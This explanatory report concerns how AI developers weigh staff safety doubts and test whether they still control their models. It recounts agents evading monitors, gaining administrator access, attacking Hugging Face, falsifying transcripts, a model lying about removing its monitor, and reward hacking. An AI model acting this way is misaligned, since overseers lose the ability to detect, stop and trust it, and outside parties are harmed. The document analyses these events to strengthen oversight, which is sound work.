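A developer needs to know whether staff are worried about the pace of the field or about its own safeguards, because the remedies are different. Pausing one model does little to slow the field, and a treaty won't promptly repair a faulty monitor. Competition is a partial answer to worries about pace, but it doesn't answer worries about safeguards. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in the week of Coxon's resignation, Altman told OpenAI's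 staff that the company might join other developers in a voluntary slowdown but that some rivals could refuse. Their refusal would be a real problem for a coordinated slowdown, but it would not affect whether OpenAI's own monitor works.

The sources in the Axios report made both forecasts and claims about existing systems. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people would trick them. The companies can check the claim that some internal models already write misleading reasoning, because those models exist.

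### Five tests for a doubt

It helps to ask first whether the doubter has seen the evidence. An engineer who has read a model's transcripts knows more than one who has read a colleague's summary. Seniority is a poor guide, since an executive may see only the summary.

The doubter also needs expertise relevant to the doubt. A security engineer can judge whether a sandbox will contain a model but may be no better than anyone else at judging whether the model is deceiving its graders. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, so he was well placed to see how quickly capabilities were growing but perhaps less so to judge how well the monitors worked.

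A doubt is more useful if it names a specific failure, because other people can then look for it and may rule it out within a day. But it would be a mistake to require staff to be this specific. According to CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, OpenAI released a model in April 2025 after some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt "off", and later admitted that this "was the wrong call". The model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, so the testers had noticed a real problem before they could describe it precisely. A vague doubt from a skilled person is a reason to investigate, even if it isn't yet a reason to stop.

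It is harder to judge whether staff formed their doubts independently. Ten people who have read the same alarming memo are closer to one witness than to ten. Hubinger's support for Coxon matters because of his position, but it isn't a second observation of a faulty system. Both men were drawing on a general argument about superintelligence that is common among AI safety researchers.

What the doubter stands to lose also matters. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his to keep. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he was also criticising, so he very likely meant what he said. But sincere people are often wrong, so what a doubter stands to lose should probably count for less than the other tests.

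| Test | Sources in the Axios report | Signers of the letter | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | Unclear; some work outside the companies | Varies; signing did not require it | Worked on models at two developers |
| Relevant skill | At least one is a researcher | Many are senior researchers | Pretraining |
| Specific failure | Hidden reasoning and evaded guardrails, in unnamed models | None | None at Anthropic; he feared future shortcuts |
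| Independence | Unknown | Low, since all endorsed one text | Partial; he also cited colleagues' private fears |
| Cost of speaking | Possibly their jobs, if identified | Low; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter | His unvested shares |

Money and careers mostly push staff towards silence. Employees who own shares lose money if a warning delays a product or frightens investors. Anthropic is now a listed company, and its shares first fell below their initial price on the morning the Axios report appeared, although nobody has shown that the report caused the fall. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away departing employees' vested equity unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat, and dropped it. Coxon described a milder form of the same pressure in a post quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits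 over 'irresponsible' AI race*, writing that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but "express fear privately".

Other biases make staff sound more alarmed than the evidence justifies. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to take safety jobs, so a safety team will contain many doubters even if the current model has no fault. Staff who contact journalists aren't a random sample either. Calling a product "too powerful to release" can also flatter the company that made it, and OpenAI was accused of doing this with GPT-2. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) allowed that some of the latest alarm might be public relations, but he thought some of it was genuine fear.

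Resignations also make staff doubts harder to weigh. When someone like Coxon leaves, the remaining staff are, on average, slightly more comfortable with the company's models, even though the models haven't changed.

### What a staff poll would be worth

None of these biases is a reason to ignore staff. How much weight their doubts deserve depends on how much more likely people are to voice a doubt when a system has a serious fault than when it doesn't. A developer who can estimate this can use a staff poll to estimate the probability that the system has a serious fault.

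Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious fault in its system at 5%, then asks 20 employees in confidence whether the system is safe, and 8 call it unsafe. Suppose also that each employee would call it unsafe with probability 0.5 if the fault exists and 0.2 if it doesn't.

The calculation is easier with odds. A 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Each "unsafe" answer multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.2, which is 2.5. Each "safe" answer multiplies them by 0.5/0.8, which is 0.625. For the whole poll:

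0.053 × 2.5^8 × 0.625^12 ≈ 0.285

Odds of 0.285 correspond to a probability of about 22%. The chance of a serious fault has more than quadrupled, even though most staff called the system safe.

This assumes that the 20 employees judge independently, which they almost certainly don't. If shared views make them equivalent to only 5 independent judges, 2 of whom doubt the system, the multiplier falls from 5.4 to about 1.5 and the chance of a fault rises only to about 7%. By the usual formula for correlated samples, a correlation of only about 0.16 between any two colleagues' answers is enough to reduce 20 judges to 5. Even 7% may be too high for some activities, depending on what the fault could do.

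The answer also changes a great deal with how likely each person is to call the system unsafe. The table varies only that likelihood and keeps the 5% starting point, the 8 doubters out of 20 and the assumption of independence.

| Who answers, and how | If the fault exists | If it doesn't | Resulting chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in a confidential poll | 50% | 20% | 22% |
| Staff in an open meeting, where half of those with doubts keep quiet | 25% | 10% | 90% |
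| A safety team that is wary of every model | 60% | 40% | 1% |

The open meeting gives the highest figure because silence there is poor evidence of safety. If 8 people speak up anyway, something is probably wrong. The wary safety team, by contrast, would produce about 8 doubters even if the model were sound.

This calculation depends on how many people were asked, which press reports leave out. Under the original assumptions, 8 doubters out of 12 people would put the chance of a fault at 92%. With 8 doubters out of 40, the chance would fall to almost nothing, because that is the number expected when the system has no fault. In this example, a poll raises the chance of a fault only if more than about a third of those asked call the system unsafe. A press report citing "more than two dozen sources" could fit any of these cases.

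Marcus proposed that companies should never release a model without an internal consensus that it is safe. If consensus meant that all 20 people had to agree, then with the same numbers a sound system would pass only about 1% of the time. A company with this rule would soon be tempted to choose 20 people who were likely to agree.

### Staff surveys as formal evidence

Anthropic already uses staff surveys as formal evidence on the narrower question of whether a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It reports the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their tests and risks. Anthropic watches for this ability because models that automate AI research could speed up progress until its safeguards no longer keep pace. The surveys don't cover whether staff would release the model.

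Anthropic used to rule out this capability by checking that a model failed a set of automated tasks, but models then began to pass them. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly reached the limits set for those tasks, so Anthropic also relied on a survey of 18 technical staff. It recruited most of them from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool, and each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research.

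| Model | People surveyed | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | None said yes; two called it nearly a complete replacement, with caveats |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Five did not choose the lowest-risk answer at first; after follow-up, 15 put the chance below 50% and one never answered directly |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | One said it already could; four saw a 50% chance after three more months of work on its tools |

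The pass mark for Opus 4.5 was generous. Anthropic would treat the survey as ruling out the capability if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. The model could still have passed if eight of the 18 participants had said it could already replace one.

For Opus 4.6, the survey became the main evidence. Zvi's reaction to this, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was "Yikes". METR, the outside assessor, later examined the survey in detail. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest available answer to the most important question was "<50% chance". The question was therefore poorly suited to showing that a risk is very low, because an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as one who thought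 it was 45%.

METR objected to other parts of the design too. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that the survey would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it had only summaries of them. Anthropic originally wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question.

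METR still agreed that the risk from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. So the conclusion was probably right, although the survey wasn't a good reason to believe it.

The answers were less reassuring for Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue" with the participants, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold one this time. It described the results as consistent with the model not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Zvi objected in *Claude Mythos The System Card* that Anthropic should have asked whether the results ruled out the model being a replacement, which they did not. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer eventually made a qualitative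 judgement, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this decision.

### Challenger and the demand for proof

Even a doubt that passes every test can be overruled if the doubters have to prove that they are right. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the US space shuttle, advised NASA not to launch the shuttle Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from leaking through the boosters' joints. The forecast for that night was well below freezing. The engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, when the seals had leaked the worst so far.

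These engineers had studied the damaged seals themselves and named the part that would fail. NASA's managers replied that the data were inconclusive, since the seals had also leaked on a warm day, and one said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, in which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to support the launch. The engineers who had objected had no vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and its seven crew members died.

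Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that it had been up to them "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Normally the managers had to show that a flight was ready. Boisjoly and his colleagues could show that the seals became less reliable in the cold, but not that the seals would fail the next day. Staff who doubt an AI model are usually in the same position, and a developer that asks them for proof has in practice decided to continue.

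The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also found that, when engineers and managers discussed temperature, they had looked mainly at flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern. The commission added the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on all 4 launches at 63°F or colder, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. NASA had also grown used to some seal damage, a habit that sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

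The Challenger disaster is a good guide to who should carry the burden of proof, but not to how often doubters are right. Few people remember the launches that worried an engineer and went well. Postponing Challenger would also have delayed it by only days, whereas a pause on a frontier model can last months.

### Collecting doubts before the decision

A developer can ask staff about their doubts before it makes a decision, so that it doesn't first learn of them from the press. The simplest method is a confidential poll before each major training run, internal deployment or release. The company should fix the list of participants in advance and include everyone who has worked closely with the model, its monitors or its security, so that it can tell what share of them have doubts. It should ask them separately, before senior staff share their views, to make the answers somewhat more independent.

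The question should concern one decision, such as the chance that releasing this version will cause a serious incident within six months. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an answer option close to "very unlikely" or the freedom to give any percentage. If the company follows up, it should talk to randomly selected people on both sides. Someone outside the management line should hold the names. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire about how its staff use AI, opens by asking for the respondent's name, which is fine for that purpose but would make a safety poll unreliable. Even without names, a manager may guess who objected in a team of five, so results from small teams should be pooled.

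If the company repeats the poll, it can also compare each set of answers with what later happened, and gradually replace the invented 0.5 and 0.2 in the calculation with estimates from its own record.

A poll shows how many staff have doubts but not why, so staff also need a way to dissent in writing. The objector would describe the failure they expect, the evidence for it and the result that would change their mind. Whoever wants to go ahead would have to reply in writing before the work starts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has a similar process, in which employees can file a "differing professional opinion", have a panel review it and appeal the outcome. A former OpenAI safety employee has called for the AI industry to bring in safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Someone could file repeated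 objections to stall a project, but a short deadline for replies would limit this, and a weak objection shouldn't take long to answer.

The dissent then has to reach someone who can overrule management. The most senior NASA officials responsible for launching Challenger did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected, because managers below them had treated the matter as settled. The same could happen to OpenAI's board. The company could send the board every poll result and written dissent directly, including the reassuring ones, so that nobody has to accuse a manager to warn the board.

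Staff should also be able to contact a non-executive director. Otherwise an employee who objects to the chief executive's decision may be appealing partly to the person who made it, as could have happened when Altman helped lead OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. If the board doesn't respond either, staff can only go outside the company, where they depend on legal protection for whistleblowers.

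## Testing whether a company still controls its systems

If an employee warns the board that the company has lost control of its models, the directors need to ask what the employee means, because people use "lost control" for three different problems.

The mildest failure of control is an unauthorized action. For example, an agent gets onto a website that staff had blocked, and they notice and stop it. A developer could record 100 of these a month and still be well in control if it caught each one within minutes. A far more serious problem is a model nobody can stop, perhaps because it has copied itself to computers its developer can't reach. A company can also lose institutional control even if all its models would shut down on command. Its managers may not know what the models are doing, or may order a stop that nobody carries out.

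### What the official definitions cover

California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The act doesn't define loss of control. Large developers must assess the risk that a model evading control could contribute to a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The act therefore covers a model nobody can stop, but it covers most unauthorized actions only if someone is hurt. A developer that has only lost track of its agents has no incident to report under the act.

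The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and OpenAI's governance framework both define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under this definition, a single unauthorized action is at most a warning sign. The definition could cover a company that can't shut a model down because it doesn't know where the model is running, but nearly all the causes listed in the code, such as deception and self-replication, are traits of the model.

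The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the strictest definition of loss of control. It uses the term only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. That means a model nobody can stop, and probably several. By this definition, nobody lost control in July 2026, because OpenAI eventually shut its agents down.

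None of these definitions gives a board a way to check whether the company still governs its models.

### Six questions for the company

The table sets out a check in six questions. The arrangement is this reference's own, and no regulator or standards body uses it.

| Question | What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company know what is running, and with what access? | The share of running jobs, counted from actual computing use, that appear in a central register with an owner and a tested list of permissions | Staff find a job or a model version that nobody had listed |
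| How soon does it learn of an unauthorized action? | Hours from the action until someone with stop authority knows about it | An outsider finds out first |
| How fast can it stop one? | Minutes from the stop order until the last affected process ends, timed in unannounced drills | Activity continues after staff have reported that it ended |
| Can it reconstruct what happened? | The share of planted incidents that an independent team can piece together from records the models cannot alter | Missing or altered records, or rival accounts that the evidence cannot settle |
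| Do staff carry out its decisions against commercial pressure? | The share of stop decisions that staff carry out in full and on time, with every exception logged | A stop ends without new evidence of safety, or someone with no authority over it gets it lifted |
| Do failures recur after staff declare them fixed? | Repeat incidents of the same kind, including those that take a new route | The failure returns once the model has comparable freedom |

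Some of these numbers can make a company look more in control than it is. A company can time only the incidents it discovers, so its average discovery time leaves out the worst cases. Staff can avoid this problem by secretly planting test cases. Suppose they arrange 20 unauthorized actions, and the monitors catch 12 within an hour and never notice the other 8. The average discovery time would be under an hour, but the test would also show that the monitors missed 40% of the actions.

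A period without failures after a fix can mislead in a similar way. If a failure used to happen at random about once a month, and the fix did nothing, there is still roughly a 60% chance of two weeks without a failure and about a 5% chance of three months without one. These figures assume that the model has as many chances to fail as before. If staff have since cut off its tools, the lack of failures is no evidence that the fix worked.

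### Applying the questions to July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case so far. OpenAI was running its models with fewer safeguards than its customers get, to measure how well they could exploit security flaws. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of what followed to an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

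METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the scale of the incident. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

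| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights in a shared internal service | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the agents and advised that the test need not stop |
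| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity knocked the service out | Responders found the intrusion, closed the known routes and let testing resume |
| 8 July | Agents got back online and rebuilt their message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Agents were at work inside OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
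| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to the agents; the next day they made the connection with Hugging Face and began shutting things down |
| 23–29 July | One more version of the model was still available | Staff had reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July, then found this version on 29 July |

OpenAI knew which tests it had started but not what access its agents had. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Hugging Face had already said that an autonomous AI system was responsible for the breach and that it didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI was running that model but didn't recognise its own agents from the description. It failed on the same question again when staff found a version of the model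 on 29 July, six days after they had reported the model family shut down.

How long OpenAI took to discover the problem depends on whether one person's knowledge counts as the company's. Somebody there saw unauthorized internet access around the day it began. The company took another 55 days to connect its agents with an attack and start containing them. Even counting from 8 July, when the agents got back online, the decisive alert took 11 days. The leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't know about the message board, although an internal team had seen it in May and on-call staff had traced an alert to it in June. So the delay came at least partly from people failing to pass on what they knew, which better detection software wouldn't have fixed.

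Software would have helped in July, however. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these tests. It estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

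Another case took longer to come out. In June 2026, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites, according to California's complaint against the company, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the Australian government in September.

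Better monitoring could have shortened the delay before August, but OpenAI chose how long to wait after that before telling the people affected. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* noted that OpenAI and other developers have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers found them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

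OpenAI's record on stopping its agents is mixed. Once staff understood what was happening, they acted quickly. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and closed 311 storage areas that the agents were using for messages. But the attack on Hugging Face was already over by then, and OpenAI hadn't ended it. Activity fell sharply after a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but METR couldn't establish why so many ended together, so a developer can't count that as evidence that its stop mechanism works.

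The agents had also weakened the systems OpenAI would need to detect and stop them. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A company can't rely on its security alerts when its agents hold such credentials.

OpenAI did best on reconstruction. Within 37 days of making the connection, it published a detailed chronology, and it gave METR about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. But METR's datasets lacked a small fraction of the messages and activity, and the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents they described as often unreliable. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts assessed. OpenAI reported that no tampering it observed had affected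 the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but the two findings may concern different records.

The two accounts also differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI called their search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR thought they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. If METR is right, a developer that only hid the answers better would still leave agents with a reason to attack any system that might reveal the scoring method.

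### Why the failure came back

OpenAI repaired the shared service on 5 and 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, the agents got back online by a different route. The repair had fixed one weakness, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for others. On 19 July a different model, from the same family as Astra, regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. In September another model in training gained limited internet access.

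Training may be part of the explanation. The research model had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the unauthorized internet access were available. An RL run also reinforces cheating that the grader doesn't catch. In one task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward.

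OpenAI then searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. Agents probed off-limits parts of their environment more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

This evidence is suggestive, and OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed. A stronger test would be to train the same model again without rewarding these behaviours and see whether they still appear. The Decoder reported that METR has argued investigators should check whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause, and that these checks could take weeks or months.

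The test also encouraged the behaviour. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the answer but kept going because they had read that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

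The incident shows much less about whether staff carry out decisions under commercial pressure. OpenAI's account of June mentions no overruled stop order, only that on-call staff judged the test could continue. The August pause in RL training suggests that the company can carry out a costly decision its executives support. The most recent evidence of what might happen when they don't is from 2023.

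### A decision that did not hold

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who resigned as president that day.

The board had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it needed other people's cooperation for the decision to last. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

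Staff had several reasons to sign. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had given them almost no explanation. They also had money at stake, since a planned deal valuing the company at about $86 billion would have let many of them sell some of their shares.

OpenAI's staff would not necessarily resist an order to stop a dangerous model. A law firm that later reviewed the events found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees who had doubts about a model might well support a board that wanted to pause it, particularly if the board published its evidence. But a pause could delay a share sale, and an investor could again offer staff jobs elsewhere.

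The dispute shows that formal authority isn't enough. The pauses of 2026 are only partly reassuring, because OpenAI's executives ordered or accepted them, so none tested whether the board could impose a pause that the chief executive opposed. A board could prepare for that case by agreeing in advance who would carry out its order, including engineers with the necessary access, and by confirming that they would take the instruction directly from the board.

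### California's 80 incidents

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the first state to do so over the cyberattacks. According to the complaint, quoted in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted to the state that it had "lost control" of its agents more than 80 times while testing them. The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found.

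IBTimes UK pointed out that these are reports by the company, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. NPR quotes the state's summary of what OpenAI said, which doesn't show whether OpenAI itself used the words "lost control" or what it would have meant by them. Most of the cases could be unauthorized actions that staff quickly contained.

The state alleges more broadly that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its safety, stonewalled the investigation and discouraged employees from speaking up. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports an allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack. The attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

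OpenAI's report supports the narrower claim that it missed warning signs. The claims that it acted knowingly and deceived the public are harder to prove, because they depend on what particular people knew when they made decisions and statements. California also argues in its complaint that nobody knows the true extent of the problem because OpenAI has not been transparent, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

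An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it, publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He added that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar break-ins by their own models, which supports Pusateri's complaint about being singled out but doesn't show that OpenAI's controls were adequate.

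The state's two claims rest on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. One reason may be that the frontier AI law requires companies to report a loss of control only when someone is killed or injured. California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people a misleading statement reached, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

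### Three grades

A board can turn its answers to the six questions into one of three grades.

| Grade | What has happened | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated failure | A model took unauthorized actions that had a known cause, and the company found and stopped them itself | Complete records; discovery and stopping times within limits the company set beforehand; an independent check that the fix addresses the cause; no repeat over a long enough period with comparable freedom |
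| Weakened control | The company can still make a stop take effect but fails at least one of the other questions | One documented failure, such as an outsider discovering an attack first or a repeat after a declared fix |
| Lost control | The company cannot stop a model, cannot tell whether it has stopped, or cannot get its own people to carry out a stop | A stop order that failed or that staff refused; copies running beyond the company's reach; or activity by its most capable models that it cannot account for and cannot show has ended |

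A company should get the mildest grade, isolated failure, only if it can produce the evidence for it. Otherwise, a board should assume that control has weakened, for the same reason that a good trigger treats a missing test result as a failed test.

On the public evidence, OpenAI's control in July 2026 was weakened. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did, warnings didn't reach the people who needed them, and the agents returned a day after testing resumed. The harsher grade, "lost control", is arguable for 8 to 19 July, when agents were extending their access inside OpenAI's own systems without its knowledge. But a stop order largely worked on 20 July, so one would probably have worked on those days too. If staff had been unable to shut down the version they discovered on 29 July, the grade would have been "lost control".

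The 80 incidents in California's complaint could support any of the three grades. The total doesn't show how many of them OpenAI found by itself, how long each went on or how many repeated an earlier failure, and those details would help determine the grade.

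## Why loss of control is hard to see from inside

A board judging its company's control of its AI systems has to rely on the company's own logs, monitors and staff. If control has weakened, these sources may also have become less reliable. An agent may have altered the log, the monitor may not have been running on the activity that mattered, and staff may have seen so many small failures that they no longer report them. The board may therefore see few signs of a problem even when the company is in serious trouble.

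### What silence proves

The most common evidence of control is that no alert has gone off. How strong this evidence is depends on how likely the monitors would be to raise an alert if developers had lost control.

Suppose a developer's monitoring covers 60% of what its agents do and catches 70% of the serious violations there (these numbers are invented). If serious violations are equally likely in monitored and unmonitored activity, the monitoring catches 42% of them (0.6 × 0.7).

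Now suppose a month passes without an alert. If serious violations happen at random, at an average of N a month, the chance of a month with no alerts is e^(−0.42N). That chance falls to 5% when 0.42N is about 3, so the 95% upper bound is:

N ≈ 3 / 0.42 ≈ 7

The month without alerts is good evidence against an average of 10 serious violations a month, but it is compatible with an average of five or six. Even perfect monitoring would only lower the upper bound on the average to three, because a month can pass without violations by chance.

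The calculation also assumes that violations are as likely in watched places as in unwatched ones. The table uses the same 70% catch rate without that assumption.

| Share of violations that happen where monitors are running | Share caught overall | Upper bound after a silent month |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | About 7 |
| 30% | 21% | About 14 |
| 10% | 7% | About 43 |
| None | 0% | No bound |

If a model misbehaves only where it isn't monitored, the monitors will raise no alerts, however many violations it commits. This can happen even if the model isn't scheming. Unmonitored parts of a network are often badly run, with loose permissions and no clear owner, so an agent may have more opportunities to misbehave there. OpenAI's agents spent several days attacking Hugging Face during tests that the company's chain-of-thought monitors didn't cover, and those monitors raised no alerts.

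Monitoring coverage can also shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened its monitoring systems while doing ordinary engineering work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the cases to 3 and 6 October. The second agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. Neither case received the severity rating that pages the security team, and no automatic system stopped either run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

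OpenAI had also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new work that ran without monitoring. In the invented example, if coverage fell from 60% to 40% in this way, the developer would still quote a bound of seven when the correct figure was almost 11. OpenAI hasn't established whether the agents in the October cases were following other instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid monitoring specifically. The distinction makes little difference to the calculation, since coverage falls either way.

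Having found no incidents from the last few weeks is even weaker evidence that none occurred, because discovery takes time. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian report on six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, gives dates showing that OpenAI found one after 10 days and another after 22.

OpenAI's published results from monitoring its internal coding agents look much better than this. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that, across tens of millions of runs monitored over five months, no real conversation triggered the highest severity level and about 1,000 triggered a moderate alert. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, along with others they had not reported.

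The monitor may catch a smaller share of all misbehaviour than of the misbehaviour employees notice. Employees mostly notice the obvious cases, not a random sample, and the obvious cases are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. A violation too subtle for both would appear in neither the employees' reports nor the monitor's flags.

When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards, it said it wanted future models to be so well aligned that the monitoring safeguards "are never triggered". This is a reasonable goal, but a broken monitor is also never triggered. As OpenAI gets closer to its goal, it will need some other way to tell whether its models are well aligned or its monitors have stopped working.

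### Evidence from the system under suspicion

Much of a developer's evidence about a model comes from the model's own reasoning, its behaviour in tests, or the judgement of other models. All of these can be misleading if something is wrong with the models.

The chain of thought is informative because models usually have to write out the intermediate steps of a hard problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) warned that this advantage may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

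A model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. Researchers at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) by adding hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time.

Training can make loss of control harder to see. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which one model read another's reasoning during coding tasks. The reasoning often openly stated a plan to cheat. When researchers penalised such thoughts in training, most of the cheating continued, but the model hid its intent.

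### The fall in Astra's monitorability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main tests, the model did a task and a second model answered a question about what it had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The second model saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. Researchers then compared the second model's answers with the truth.

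Monitors given only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, as did monitors given everything. Most of this decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Monitors given only the actions did better on Astra, although in one test this was because Astra hid the violation less well.

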